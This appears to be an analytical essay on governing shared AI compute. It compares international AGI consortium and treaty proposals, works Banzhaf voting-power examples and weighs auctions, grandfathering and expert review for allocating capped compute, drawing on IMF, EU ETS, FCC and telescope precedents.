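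Belfield replies that rising costs are concentrating power anyway. By his count, only four or five large technology companies and their partners could work at the frontier in 2024, so his partnership might reduce four projects to one. He wants Congress and the courts to oversee it. Even that reduction would remove the competition that the 2024 essay relies on. The 2026 Forethought design has a better safeguard, because nine governments with kill switches could act even if the project ignored its own rules. But half the machines would be in the United States, where somebody might disconnect the switches first. The design's author has also become more hesitant about an international project since first writing the note, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI do what its developers intend.

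In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under the safety rules of their host country, without a new organisation. Investors around the world, including foreign governments, could buy voting shares, and company managers would decide what the chips run. Bostrom doubts that an international project could be set up quickly, compete with the best companies or keep its secrets with staff from nearly 200 countries. He acknowledges that his model would leave people in poor countries with very little influence. The host government could still block products or restrict their export.

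### What the rules leave open

Readers can check a written proposal for whether its rules are consistent and cover the cases that will arise. MAGIC's treatment of narrow models and the two versions of the Forethought ban both fail that check, though better drafting could fix them. Even a well-drafted proposal cannot show that states would sign or obey it, and Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly leave political feasibility aside.

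Intelsat's history provides some evidence that states might accept a consortium. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, despite a clear technological lead, founded Intelsat with its allies in 1964 and accepted less control over it in 1973. The first agreements ruled out separate regional systems, which the later ones allowed. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for more than a decade, but then lost market share to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

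The comparison with Intelsat supports the claim that a leading country will sometimes share control of a strategic technology. But the United States wanted a Cold War propaganda victory from Intelsat, and its lead in communications satellites gave it far less power over its partners than AGI might. The Forethought treaty would also delay its permanent rules until as late as five years after AGI arrives or 2045, whichever comes first, and by then the strongest member may have little reason to bargain.

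Even if every state obeyed, someone would have to allocate the compute each day. In a single month, a safety team might want to test a model, the contractor might want to train its successor, and a member's health ministry might want capacity to run the current one. None of the four proposals names an office that would rank those requests. The blueprint comes closest by linking access to contributions, which determines how much compute each member gets but not which projects run. MAGIC might include a "compute bank" that people could use remotely. Hausenloy and colleagues say its staff would monitor usage, but don't say how they would decide who gets time. In the Forethought design, the members choose the contractor, which would then probably set the schedule by default. A university that wanted 500 chips for three months could have to apply to a company that wants the same chips for its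 own training run.

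## What voting-power calculations show about seats, shares and vetoes

Whichever office schedules the chips would answer to member states, which would settle the bigger questions by voting. A country's share of the votes can be a very poor guide to its control over the result. Between 1958 and 1972, Luxembourg had one of the 17 votes in the Council of the European Communities, the forerunner of the European Union. A qualified majority required 12 votes. The other five members had two or four votes each, so their combined votes could never total 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have changed the result. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) describes Luxembourg as probably the most famous case of a member with votes but no influence.

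### How the Banzhaf index works

The Banzhaf index measures how often a member's vote changes the result. To calculate it, list every possible coalition, meaning every group of members that might vote yes. A member is *critical* to a winning coalition if the proposal would fail without that member. If member *i* is critical in ηᵢ coalitions, its share of the power is

βᵢ = ηᵢ / (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ).

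Suppose A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a proposal needs 51.

| Winning coalition | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A and B |
| A and C | 51 | A and C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

A is critical to three winning coalitions, and B and C to one each, so A has 60% of the power and the others have 20% each. B has 49 times as many votes as C but the same power. If the members raise the threshold to 52, A and C can no longer win together. A and B then have half the power each, and C, like Luxembourg, has none.

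A related measure, the *power of the body to act*, is the share of all possible coalitions that can pass a proposal. The example has eight possible coalitions, including the empty one. Three of them win at a threshold of 51, but only two win at 52.

### Councils in the AI proposals

In Forethought's Intelsat for AGI, votes follow ownership. The United States gets 52%, and the eight other founders share 15%. The plan reserves 10% for countries in good standing and sells the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. Most decisions need a simple majority. The United States can pass or block these alone, so its Banzhaf power on them is 100% and every other voter's is zero. Japan's would stay at zero even if it doubled its investment.

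Major decisions, such as deploying a model, need two thirds of the votes. None can pass without the United States, because the other members together have only 48%. The nine founders together have 67%, just enough to pass a major decision, so if one of them dissented, the rest would probably need votes from outside the group.

The main text of the note also requires six of the nine founders to agree, but the draft treaty in its appendix omits this condition. Without it, the United States could reach the two-thirds threshold with support from later buyers and override all eight of its founding partners.

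The missing condition matters even more if companies buy the 23%, because companies would get no votes. The note leaves unclear whether their shares would still count in the total. If they didn't, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, and could take major decisions alone. The same would be true at the start, before anyone had bought the shares. With the founders' condition, the United States would need five of the eight other founders, and its power over deployment would fall from 100% to about 25%. It would be critical in all 93 winning coalitions, while each other founder would be critical in 35 and have about 9% of the power.

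Countries in good standing would have very little say under either version. Half of their 10% is split equally and half by population. With 180 countries, each would get less than 0.03% from the equal half, and even India would have roughly 1% in total. A seat on the board requires more than 1% of the investment.

The September 2025 draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gives each of its 15 council members one vote. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have guaranteed seats but no veto. All the treaty's parties elect the other ten members for two-year terms, with one vote per party and seats spread across the world's regions. Each council member therefore has a fifteenth of the voting power, or 6.7%.

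When the technical staff propose changing a compute limit, the council has 24 hours to look for consensus, and then a majority of those present and voting decides. The quorum is ten, so six votes can be enough, or fewer if some members abstain. The United States and China could both lose such a vote, which would make it hard to persuade either to join. Exemptions need two thirds of the council, so the university's protein model would need ten votes if everyone attends, and any six members could block the exemption.

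Scher and colleagues start the council with two members, the United States and China, which must both agree to anything it initiates. Only one of the four possible coalitions wins, so each government has half the voting power and every other country has none. The council may invite other countries to debate and share sensitive information with them, but they can't vote. It may also add full members, which Scher and colleagues expect to be states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development. If the new members got the same veto, only one of the 32 possible coalitions in a five-member council would win. Council members would fund the agreement's budget, whereas all parties would pay under the September draft.

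Company shares can separate money from control even further. In one version of the investor-owned model Bostrom describes, some shares carry one vote and others carry ten. If one investor owned a tenth of the company, all in ten-vote shares, and the other owners held only one-vote shares, that investor would have 100 votes for every 90 of theirs, which is 53% of the votes and all of the Banzhaf power.

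### Votes at the IAEA, the IMF and Intelsat

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works much like the September draft. Its 35-member Board of Governors gives each member one vote and settles most questions by simple majority. Eleven countries won two-year seats in September 2026, according to Yicai's *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026). Eleven are elected each year, so elected members hold 22 seats. The Board itself fills the other 13, mostly with countries that have advanced nuclear industries.

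Equal votes don't help a country that can't get a seat. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the IAEA's Board, counts 12 IAEA members that belong to no regional group and therefore can't join the Board. The Board has grown from 23 seats to 35, but an amendment agreed in 1999 still hasn't entered into force. An AI council that elected members by region would need to assign every country to a region from the start.

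The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, allocates most votes in proportion to each member's quota, the amount it contributes. It divides the rest, called basic votes, equally among its 191 members. Petróczy calculated every member's Banzhaf power on the Board of Governors, the IMF's highest body.

| Measure | United States | Japan | China | Germany | Brazil |
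|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 16.49% | 6.14% | 6.08% | 5.31% | 2.22% |
| Power at a 50% threshold | 23.26% | 5.54% | 5.49% | 4.84% | 2.05% |
| Power at an 85% threshold | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.58% |

At a 50% threshold, the United States gains power because it votes as one block while the remaining votes are spread over 190 countries that may disagree. Some of the most important decisions require 85%. The United States is the only country that can block these alone, since the others have 83.51% of the votes between them, even though its power seems to collapse at this threshold.

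This happens because the index gives equal weight to every coalition. Very few random coalitions reach 85%, and most of those barely do, so losing any large member would take them below the threshold. Real majorities can be larger. In December 2023, governors with 92.86% of the votes approved a 50% increase in quotas (IMF 2023). If Japan had withdrawn, 86.7% would have remained, still enough to pass. The United States was the only member whose withdrawal alone would have defeated the increase. Judging a veto over AI training by the index alone would therefore badly underestimate its power.

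Petróczy finds that a threshold of 58% or 59% would bring each country's voting power closest to its share of votes. At 58%, American power would be 16.93%. Kurz (2016), in *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF*, had already found that Banzhaf shares are rather sensitive to the threshold. Negotiators who agree on shares first and set the threshold last may therefore undo much of what they agreed. A country can also gain power while losing votes, and Petróczy cites an analysis showing that an earlier IMF reform would have had this effect on 38 countries.

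A smaller Executive Board of 25 directors, many of whom represent groups of countries, handles most of the IMF's daily business. Ethiopia shares a director with 16 other African states, and together they have 1.40% of the votes, according to Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*. Standard indices can measure the group's power but not Ethiopia's power within it. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) tries to address this limitation.

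The original Intelsat moved away from control by one country. Its 1964 interim agreement gave Comsat, the company representing the United States, 61% of the votes, though important decisions also needed at least 12.5 percentage points from other members. The permanent rules of 1973 capped any one governor at 40%. A substantive decision could then pass in two ways: with two thirds of the votes and at least four governors, or with the support of all but three governors, whatever their shares. The United States had enough votes to block the first route, but could not block the second alone. Intelsat for AGI has no comparable way around an American veto.

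### Do votes predict influence?

Studies of the IMF report precise figures, but they offer less direct evidence than that precision implies. Many compare models of voting, and the choice of model can change the result completely. Petróczy gives the example of a body in which one member has 20% of the votes and 300 small members share the rest. At a 50% threshold, the large member has 99.89% of the power on the Banzhaf index but 24.92% on the Shapley–Shubik index, which averages over every order in which members might join a coalition.

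Petróczy prefers the Banzhaf index because earlier comparisons with voting behaviour and outcomes found that the alternative tends to underestimate the largest member's power in bodies of this kind. Those findings support using the Banzhaf index for a consortium with one dominant investor and many small ones. They don't show that 23.26% accurately measures American influence over any particular IMF decision.

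Models that include political ties give different results. In one by Aleskerov and colleagues, which Petróczy reviews, the Dutch-led group of countries has more power than the United States at the 85% threshold. In other work on regional blocs, a united Europe could rival the United States, but Asian countries struggled to rival it even together.

The voting procedure also matters when there are more than two options. *Influence in Weighted Committees* (2019) extends the calculation to choices among three candidates and finds that a 2016 increase in emerging economies' votes raised their power under every procedure tested. According to Petróczy, the same research found that the procedure often affects influence more than a change in votes does. If an AI council chose one of three large training projects by simple plurality, a large voting bloc could win approval for a project that most members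 ranked last.

### Contribution, population or equal states

Weighting votes by contribution gives rich countries a reason to pay. The IMF's (2026) guiding principles for its next reforms tie representation to responsibilities as well as rights. Forethought defends the American majority as feasible, since the likely alternative is a project the United States controls entirely. But if votes were proportional to chips, the United States could win any vote alone under either a simple-majority or a two-thirds rule, because about 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has gone there.

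Weighting votes by population treats people equally, but the weights are not necessarily proportional to population. Suppose each country's citizens vote independently on how their delegate should act. In a country of *n* people, the chance that one person's vote decides the result is roughly proportional to 1/√*n*. Giving each delegate votes in proportion to √*n* would therefore make every citizen's influence about the same. India has about 275 times New Zealand's population, so it would get about 17 times as many votes. If people within a country mostly want the same thing and countries disagree with one another, the research Petróczy reviews supports votes in direct proportion to population.

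That second case seems closer to allocating compute, because most people in a country would benefit if it received more. But contributing chips is a weaker basis for deciding who may do dangerous training runs, because an accident could harm people in countries that contributed none.

Equal votes for states protect small countries and are easy to administer, but they also let governments representing less than a tenth of the world's people form a majority. A double majority limits this problem while still protecting small countries, because it requires enough countries as well as enough weighted votes. The IMF uses one to amend its founding articles, requiring three fifths of the members with 85% of the votes, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017).

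The formula the founders choose may be difficult to change. The IMF agreed its present quota formula in 2008, and a new one needs 85% of the votes. Boston University (2025) notes that this threshold effectively gives the United States and Europe a veto over a reform that could reduce their shares. *Ethiopia May Gain Voice in IMF Quota Reform* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the IMF was still exploring a formula that could raise Ethiopia's share, while a group of developing countries wanted protection for small members.

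AI chips would make outdated shares a much more serious problem. The IMF must review quotas at least every five years. If the chip capacity sold each quarter kept doubling every nine months, it would grow about a hundredfold in those five years. Votes based on the chips each country had at the start would soon bear little relation to who was supplying the pool.

### Blocking and acting

A higher voting threshold protects members from decisions they dislike, but makes it harder to decide anything. The table below assumes that everyone votes. For major decisions in Intelsat for AGI, it also assumes that the founders' condition applies, that companies hold the 23%, and that their shares are not counted.

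| Decision | Largest member's power | Coalitions that can pass it | Smallest group that can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI, ordinary | 100% | 50% | The United States |
| Intelsat for AGI, major | 25% | 18% | The United States |
| September draft, ordinary | 6.7% | 50% | Eight members |
| September draft, carve-out | 6.7% | 15% | Six members |
| November draft | 50% | 25% | The United States or China |
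| IMF, 50% threshold | 23.26% | About 50% | The nine largest members |
| IMF, 85% threshold | 2.90% | Below 0.01% | The United States |

The last percentage is a rough estimate from the IMF's voting weights. Taken literally, it would mean that the IMF almost never passes anything that requires an 85% majority. In practice, members bargain until enough of them agree, but this can take years. The IMF board reform agreed in 2010 took effect only in January 2016, after a long delay in the US Congress. The IMF has also repeatedly extended the deadline for members to consent to the quota increase of December 2023, most recently to November 2026.

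For pooled compute, the effect of deadlock depends on what happens when the council does nothing. Under the November draft, deadlock would keep new training runs from starting, but it would also let an emergency cut to a compute limit lapse. If a council can't agree on a new schedule for a shared machine, chips might sit idle or last year's allocation might continue. A supermajority rule therefore isn't necessarily safer. Drafters could set a low threshold for stopping a dangerous run and a high one for restarting it.

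### Influence outside the vote

The Banzhaf index doesn't account for alliances unless they are added to the calculation. In the September draft's council, five members acting separately together have a third of the power. If those five always voted as a bloc and the other ten voted independently, the five would have about 56% of the power. The five permanent members of the Security Council are unlikely to vote as a bloc, but five close allies might.

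The index also doesn't measure control over the agenda. In both treaty drafts, the technical staff propose changes to definitions and monitoring rules, so the head of that staff can shape many decisions without a vote. For example, a council can't approve an exemption for protein models if nobody proposes one. In Intelsat for AGI, the company that builds the models could have similar influence by deciding which training plans the members see.

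Threats to leave may matter most. The Netherlands would have no voting power on ordinary decisions in Intelsat for AGI, but the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that chipmakers need for the most advanced chips. Forethought lists a threat to withhold such equipment among the ways other countries could persuade the United States to share control in the first place. Withholding the machines would reduce the supply of new chips slowly, whereas the United States could immediately seize the half of the existing chips on its territory, unless the founders' kill switches worked.

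## Auctions, past use or official choice: dividing capped compute

A council can vote to limit total compute without settling who gets it. If approved applicants want more than the limit allows, someone has to divide the compute among them. In an *auction*, the highest bidders get it. *Grandfathering* divides it in proportion to past use. Under *administrative assignment*, officials decide, sometimes on the advice of expert reviewers. A *lottery* picks recipients at random.

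### One limit and three applicants

Suppose compute is capped at 100 units. Firm A wants 80 and would earn 10 from each, before paying for it. Firm B wants 40 and would earn 7 from each. University C wants 30 for research worth 12 a unit to the public, but it can pay only 2 a unit. In the past, A used 70% of the compute and B used 30%.

| Rule | A | B | C | Total value | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
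| Auction | 80 | 20 | 0 | 940 | Rich firms, and whoever receives the proceeds |
| Grandfathering without trade | 70 | 30 | 0 | 910 | Incumbents |
| Grandfathering with trade | 80 | 20 | 0 | 940 | Incumbents |
| 30 units reserved for C, the rest auctioned | 70 | 0 | 30 | 1,060 | Applicants whom officials favour |
| Lottery, on average | 58 | 23 | 18 | 967 | Newcomers |

In the auction, A outbids everyone for its 80 units and B takes the remaining 20. If all buyers pay 7 per unit, the price at which demand matches supply, the auctioneer collects 700. A makes a profit of 240 and B breaks even.

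Grandfathering without trade produces slightly less because B uses ten units that A could use better. If the firms may trade, A will buy those ten at some price between 7 and 10. Each firm then uses as much as it would have after an auction, but the firms keep the 700 they would have paid. C gets nothing with or without trade because it has no past use.

Reserving 30 units for C gives the best total if officials are right about what the research is worth. C's units displace 20 units of B's work and 10 of A's, worth 240 together, so to justify the reserve, officials need to know only that the research is worth at least 8 a unit. But if it were worth 4 a unit, the total would drop to 820, and C's application might look just as good.

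For the lottery, suppose officials draw the applicants in random order and each takes what it wants until the compute runs out. The total ranges from 880 to 1,060 across the six possible orders. The average is higher than the auction's total in this example only because C has a chance of getting some compute.

### How trade changes the result

If the market price of a unit is 7, a firm that received one for free gives up 7 by using it instead of selling it. A firm without a unit would have to spend the same 7 to buy one. Both will use a unit only if it is worth more than 7 to them, so the first allocation determines who gets richer but not who uses the chips.

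Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose tradable allowances for AI inference, and their model gives the same result. A firm that uses *x* units of compute suffers a loss of 1/*x*ᵏ from imperfect performance, which shrinks as *x* grows. Running costs are *a* per unit, and the firm can buy or sell allowances at a price of *b*. It does best by using

*x* = (*k* / (*a* + *b*))¹ᐟ⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾.

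The firm's free allocation doesn't appear in the formula. With *k* = 1 and *a* and *b* both 0.01, the firm uses about 7.1 units, compared with 10 if there were no allowances. It sells 2.9 units if it receives 10 for free, and buys 2.1 if it receives 5.

The model assumes that no firm can influence the price, which is unrealistic for frontier AI, where a few developers use most of the compute. If A held all 100 units, it would normally sell B the 20 it didn't need. But if B competed for A's customers, A might make more money by leaving those units idle, which would reduce the total to 800.

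A firm might also hoard allowances in the hope that the price will rise. Carbon markets let companies save unused allowances for later years, and Bornstein and Bedi would let AI firms do the same. This is a bad idea for a safety limit because saved allowances could allow a burst of training far above the annual limit. Allowances that expire after a month or a quarter would prevent this, though a firm could still waste them to hurt a rival.

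A ban on resale would leave the grandfathered allocation stuck at 910, but the reserve for C probably needs one. C could sell its 30 units for at least 210, and a university short of money might well do so, which would put A and B back at 80 and 20 units. The money could support other research, but not the project officials wanted to support. Governments may also block sales, for example by refusing an export licence when the buyer is in a rival country.

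The first allocation matters again if firms can influence their future allocations. Bornstein and Bedi would hand out allowances in proportion to the FLOP each company uses, adjusted by a benchmark for energy efficiency. A company that expanded would later receive a larger allowance, and the formula does not account for the incentive this creates to use more compute. There would also be no fixed total. That may be acceptable given their aims of saving energy and helping smaller companies, but it would defeat the purpose of a safety limit.

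### Free allowances in Europe

The EU Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, limits greenhouse gas emissions from power stations, heavy industry and airlines. A company needs one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent, that it emits. The European Court of Auditors explained in *The EU's Emissions Trading System* (2020) that until 2012 governments gave away almost all allowances, in amounts based on past emissions. Many companies received more than they needed, especially after the 2008 recession cut production, and the price of allowances collapsed.

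Companies also charged customers for allowances that they had received free. The argument about trade predicts this, because a power station that burns coal uses up an allowance it could have sold. Öko-Institut's *Free allocation of emission allowances and CDM/JI credits within the EU ETS* estimates that the electricity producers it studied took in an extra €39 billion over the first two trading periods, a significant part of it because of free allocation. CE Delft's *Additional profits of sectors and firms from the EU ETS* (2021) puts the additional profits of 15 industrial sectors in 19 countries between 2008 and 2019 at €30 billion to more than €50 billion, of which €26 billion to €46 billion came from passing on the cost of allowances. Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group, commissioned the CE Delft study, but the auditors also concluded that many companies had made windfall profits.

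Since 2013, power companies have generally had to buy their allowances, because they can pass on the cost. Member states received €42 billion from auctions between 2012 and June 2019. Eight poorer countries kept giving power companies free allowances, on condition that they modernise. Most of the modernisation money went into refurbishing coal plants, and the auditors found that the carbon intensity of electricity fell much less there than elsewhere. Some of these countries already depended heavily on coal, so free allowances may explain only part of the difference.

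Free allocation has also proved hard to end. EU law describes it as transitional, but in July 2026 the European Commission proposed continuing it beyond 2030, as Xinhua reported in *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026). Industries protected by a carbon levy on imports would keep some free allowances until 2038, four years longer than planned. Clean Air Task Force's *EU Emissions Trading System* (2026) values free allocation at tens of billions of euros a year. Under the Commission's proposal, a company would receive 80% of its allocation once officials approved its investment plan, and the rest after it had invested and verifiably cut emissions. If it never invested, officials generally could not reclaim the 80%. In November, a leaked compromise text offered industry further concessions, according to Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon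 market reform is softened* (2026).

AI companies would have similar reasons to defend a free share of compute. They could charge customers the full market value of the allowances, and a new company would have to buy from its established rivals. Still, giving out allowances generously need not make the cap ineffective. Emissions covered by the EU system have fallen by roughly 47%, after regulators tightened a cap that was too loose at first (Christoph 2026, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*).

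### From hearings to auctions for radio spectrum

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses radio frequencies, has used three of the four methods. In comparative hearings, officials heard the rival applicants and picked a winner. The agency also ran lotteries and held its first spectrum auction in July 1994. According to the FCC, hearings took 720 days on average, lotteries 412 and auctions 233. Its first 14 auctions raised more than $13.6 billion.

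Auctions may not explain the whole difference in speed, since the agency was praising its own programme and the licences it auctioned may have differed from those it assigned by hearing. But the Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress, also judged that auctions had distributed licences quickly, efficiently and at low cost compared with the alternatives. Auction receipts far exceeded almost every forecast.

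Another paper on the FCC website argues that the winner of a hearing typically gets a windfall at the public's expense, either by running a profitable service or by selling the licence. Banning resale would hide the windfall without removing it, since the winner would still have the profitable service, and would keep the licence from someone who could use it better. This reasoning is strong when all the applicants are companies, but weaker for a university, whose research may be worth far more to the public than the university can pay.

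Auctions don't have to shut out newcomers. Of the 608 winners in the FCC's early auctions, 484 were "designated entities", a legal category that includes small businesses and firms owned by women or members of minorities, according to RCR Wireless' *Spectrum auctions work, FCC tells Congress in 42-page report*. The count doesn't show how much spectrum they won, and special rules helped them. For broadcasting licences, the FCC adopted a "new entrant" bidding credit, a discount on a winning bid.

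A credit could also help University C, but C can pay only 2, so it would need a discount of about 71% to match B's bid of 7 and 80% to match A's bid of 10. A credit that large is close to a grant, and officials would again have to judge which applicants deserve one.

### What applicants spend on winning

When a government gives away something valuable, applicants will spend money to get it. *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (Krueger, 1974) studies this problem for import licences, which were very valuable in countries that strictly limited imports. Economists call the extra income from such a licence a rent, and efforts to win it rent-seeking.

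Some countries gave out licences in proportion to the size of each firm's factory. Firms could then have good reason to expand factories that already stood partly idle, to get more licences. If an approval body allocated compute in proportion to the chips each company owned, companies might buy chips they didn't need. If it used past consumption, they might run pointless jobs beforehand to raise their share.

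For consumer goods, governments often divided import licences among everyone who applied. This attracted too many importers, each too small to operate efficiently. A compute lottery could have the same effect if winners could sell their allocations, because anyone could enter without having a project.

Where officials chose the winners, firms competed for their favour. They moved to the capital or sent staff there, and some paid bribes, hired officials' relatives or offered officials jobs after retirement. Well-connected applicants had an advantage that had little to do with how they would use the goods.

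Krueger estimated that total rents in India in 1964 were 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3% of national income, with import licences accounting for about 70% of them. For Turkey in 1968, she compared the landed cost of a sample of imports with their wholesale prices. After allowing wholesalers a 50% markup, she found that the licences were worth more than two and a half times the original price of the goods. For all imports, the licences' value came to about 15% of gross national product.

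These figures measure the value of the rents, though people often quote them as the cost of rent-seeking. Marginal Revolution's *Corruption and the history of development economics* (2012) points out that this value is only an upper limit on what firms spent competing for the rents. Krueger thought it difficult, if not impossible, to observe how fully firms competed. Mohammad and Whalley's *Rent Seeking in India* (1984) estimated the cost at 30–45% of GNP for 1980–81 by covering many more kinds of control and assuming that the cost equals the full value of the rents. That assumption probably makes the estimate too high.

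Even modest rent-seeking could outweigh the benefits of official choice. In the 100-unit example, officials who knew everything could assign the compute perfectly and create 1,060 in value, which is 120 more than the auction. But the compute they gave away would be worth 700 at the auction price. If applicants spent just over a sixth of that on lobbying and unnecessary chips, the advantage would be gone. Auction payments aren't wasted in this way, because the recipient can use the money.

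Fixed shares for different kinds of work would give officials fewer individual decisions to make, and applicants fewer to lobby over. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a regulator that divides compute between safety research and services for customers, with shares that can change when AI reaches an observable milestone. The model allows for the possibility that capacity may sit idle if nobody can move it to another use, and that some safety research also makes models more capable. Companies would also have a reason to label ordinary research as safety research.

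### Can safety permission travel with a traded allowance?

Christoph proposes tradable permits for the most consequential training runs. A regulator would limit the compute available for those runs in a given period and auction permits for it. Some of the revenue could pay for auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them, so those countries would benefit even if their own companies couldn't afford to bid.

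The number of permits a developer needed would also depend on a safety multiplier, based on independent evaluators' assessment of its safeguards and the risk of misuse. Christoph doesn't explain what would happen to the multiplier when a permit was sold. If it stayed with the permit, a careless company could buy a careful one's good rating, so the multiplier would have to be recalculated for each buyer.

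Suppose A has a multiplier of 1 and B, with better safeguards, has a multiplier of 0.5. One permit now lets B run two units, worth 14, so B can outbid A. B buys 20 permits and runs all 40 of its units, while A buys the other 80 permits and runs 80 units. This rewards B for its safeguards, as Christoph intends. But 100 permits now cover 120 units, so the regulator would have to issue fewer permits if it wanted a firm limit on physical compute.

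Trade works well for carbon dioxide because a tonne does the same damage to the climate whoever emits it. Christoph acknowledges that compute is different. An inspector approves a training run on the basis of its code, data and security, and a developer doesn't acquire any of these by buying an allowance. Trade could also concentrate compute in one place. If ten laboratories with ten units each sold everything to one developer, the total would remain 100, but that developer could train a model with ten times as much compute as any one of the laboratories had.

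So the buyer would need its own permission, and a limit on the size of each run would have to remain. These checks would make the market less competitive. If only one firm had permission for large runs, it would be the only buyer for many allowances and could insist on a low price. The approval body could also make a firm's allowances much less useful by refusing its workloads. But a firm that had to pause a run could sell its unused allowances and recover some of its costs, which might make it less inclined to resist the pause.

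### Dividing the limit between countries

An international limit may require governments to divide the compute among themselves before any company can bid. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, under an arrangement called Plan A. A LessWrong review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, quotes the plan's permit rules, under which participating countries would let their production of robots and compute grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032, the American limit would be 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, and a permit for one robot would cost about $200,000.

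Wealthy buyers would gain most from these permits. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe the permits as freely tradable and sold to the highest bidder, and they expect ownership of capital to stay concentrated. They consider it more effective to give everyone a share of capital, or an income funded by taxes on capital.

The LessWrong review expects national limits to be the hardest part of Plan A to negotiate. It considers limiting robots by population or by how many each country already has, and sees no obvious compromise between China and the United States. Chips would cause a similar dispute. Dividing compute according to sales since 2022 would give the United States about seven times as much as China, while dividing it by population would give China about four times as much as the United States. Trade might settle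 this between two firms, but it is unlikely to do so here because each government cares how much compute the other has and may refuse to sell at any price.

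## How reliably experts choose: evidence from telescopes and supercomputers

Officials who assign compute by merit need experts to compare the projects. Observatories and scientific supercomputing centers have allocated time this way for decades, and studies of their records show how much an applicant's success depends on which experts sit on the panel.

### How applicants get time

The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) runs the science programme of the Hubble Space Telescope. STScI's *Hubble Space Telescope Call for Proposals for Cycle 34* invited organisations of every kind, American or foreign, to apply for the year beginning in November 2026. Astronomers submitted 884 proposals by the April deadline (Hamanowicz 2026, *HST Cycle 34*). The 780 requests for regular observing time totalled 20,487 orbits of the Earth, about 7.5 times the number available.

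STScI (2026) recruited more than 200 reviewers for this round. External reviewers submitted grades and comments in May, 94 others served on panels that met for four days in June, and an executive committee met the following week. On the James Webb Space Telescope, which the institute also operates, the committee only makes recommendations and the institute's director decides (STScI, *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection*, 2026). Hubble's technical check comes after the scientific choice. Successful applicants must submit complete details of their observations and get full approval only once those details are acceptable (STScI, *HST Proposal Submission Policies*).

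INCITE, a programme of the US Department of Energy, is closer to pooled compute. It grants time on two supercomputers, Frontier and Aurora, for both AI and simulations. For 2026, it awarded a protein-design project at the University of Chicago 550,000 node-hours on Aurora (INCITE, 2025). A node-hour is one hour on one of the thousands of linked computers in the machine.

At INCITE, the technical check comes before the award. Applicants submit up to 15 pages on their research and test results showing that their software runs well at large scale. Panels of scientists judge the likely impact, which carries the most weight, while computing experts judge whether the team is ready. A committee of the computing centres' managers then picks the winners and may consider readiness alongside the panels' rankings. The committee often has to choose between supporting more projects and giving each one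 enough computing time, so it may reduce a request. The Department of Energy must also approve every project.

For 2026, applicants requested 2.2 times as much computing time as INCITE awarded on Frontier and 1.8 times as much as it awarded on Aurora, according to *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar* (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, 2026). The panels considered 88% of the 142 proposals meritorious, but INCITE awarded time to only 75, so it turned down about 50 that the panels thought deserved support.

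Projects that already had computing time did much better than new proposals. INCITE renewed 19 of the 20 existing projects that applied and accepted 56 of 122 new proposals. The year before, it renewed all 36 and accepted 45 of 110 new proposals, according to figures published by OLCF, the Oak Ridge computing centre. Renewal applicants had already won a multi-year award and needed permission to reapply, so a higher success rate is reasonable. Still, renewals made up over a third of the awards in those two years, which left less than two-thirds for new proposals.

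INCITE allocates 60% of the time on these machines. Another 30% goes to a separate programme tied to the department's mission, and the centres' directors may give out the last 10% at any time of year. The directors' reserve helps new teams collect the test results they need for a full application. But the centres' managers award it for strategic impact and feasibility without an outside panel, so a pool with a large reserve would let its director bypass the reviewers.

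INCITE's published rules (2024) allow rejected applicants to appeal if there was a procedural or clerical error. Applicants receive the reviewers' reports but not the ratings or rankings, so an error in the ranking would be hard for them to discover. Those who win an appeal get computing time only when some becomes available, because the programme has already allocated the year's supply.

### Conflicts of interest

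STScI's *Conflicts of Interest* treats reviewers as conflicted if they belong to the proposing team, recently taught or studied under one of its members, or are involved in a closely competing proposal. INCITE reviewers must sign conflict-of-interest forms. They leave the discussion of any proposal in which they have an interest and don't rate it.

These rules work in astronomy because other qualified people are usually available. For the largest AI training runs, many of the people who understand the methods work at a few companies that would compete for the same chips. Excluding them all would leave the panel short of expertise, but companies could read their rivals' plans if their employees served on it. A pool might need to employ its own reviewers and restrict which companies they could join afterwards.

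### How often reviewers agree

The European Southern Observatory (ESO), an intergovernmental organisation with telescopes in Chile, asked each member of a six-person panel to grade proposals from 1 (best) to 5 before the panel met. Some referees are harsher than others, so ESO adjusts their grades. If referee *j* gives grades with an average of *m*ⱼ and a standard deviation of *s*ⱼ, and the typical values for all referees are *m* and *s*, a grade *g* becomes

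*g*′ = *m* + (*s* / *s*ⱼ)(*g* − *m*ⱼ).

Suppose a harsh referee's scores have an average of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4, compared with 2.4 and 0.6 for referees in general. A 2.6 from this referee becomes 1.8. The adjustment assumes that each referee received proposals of similar quality, and it doesn't resolve disagreements between referees about which proposal is better.

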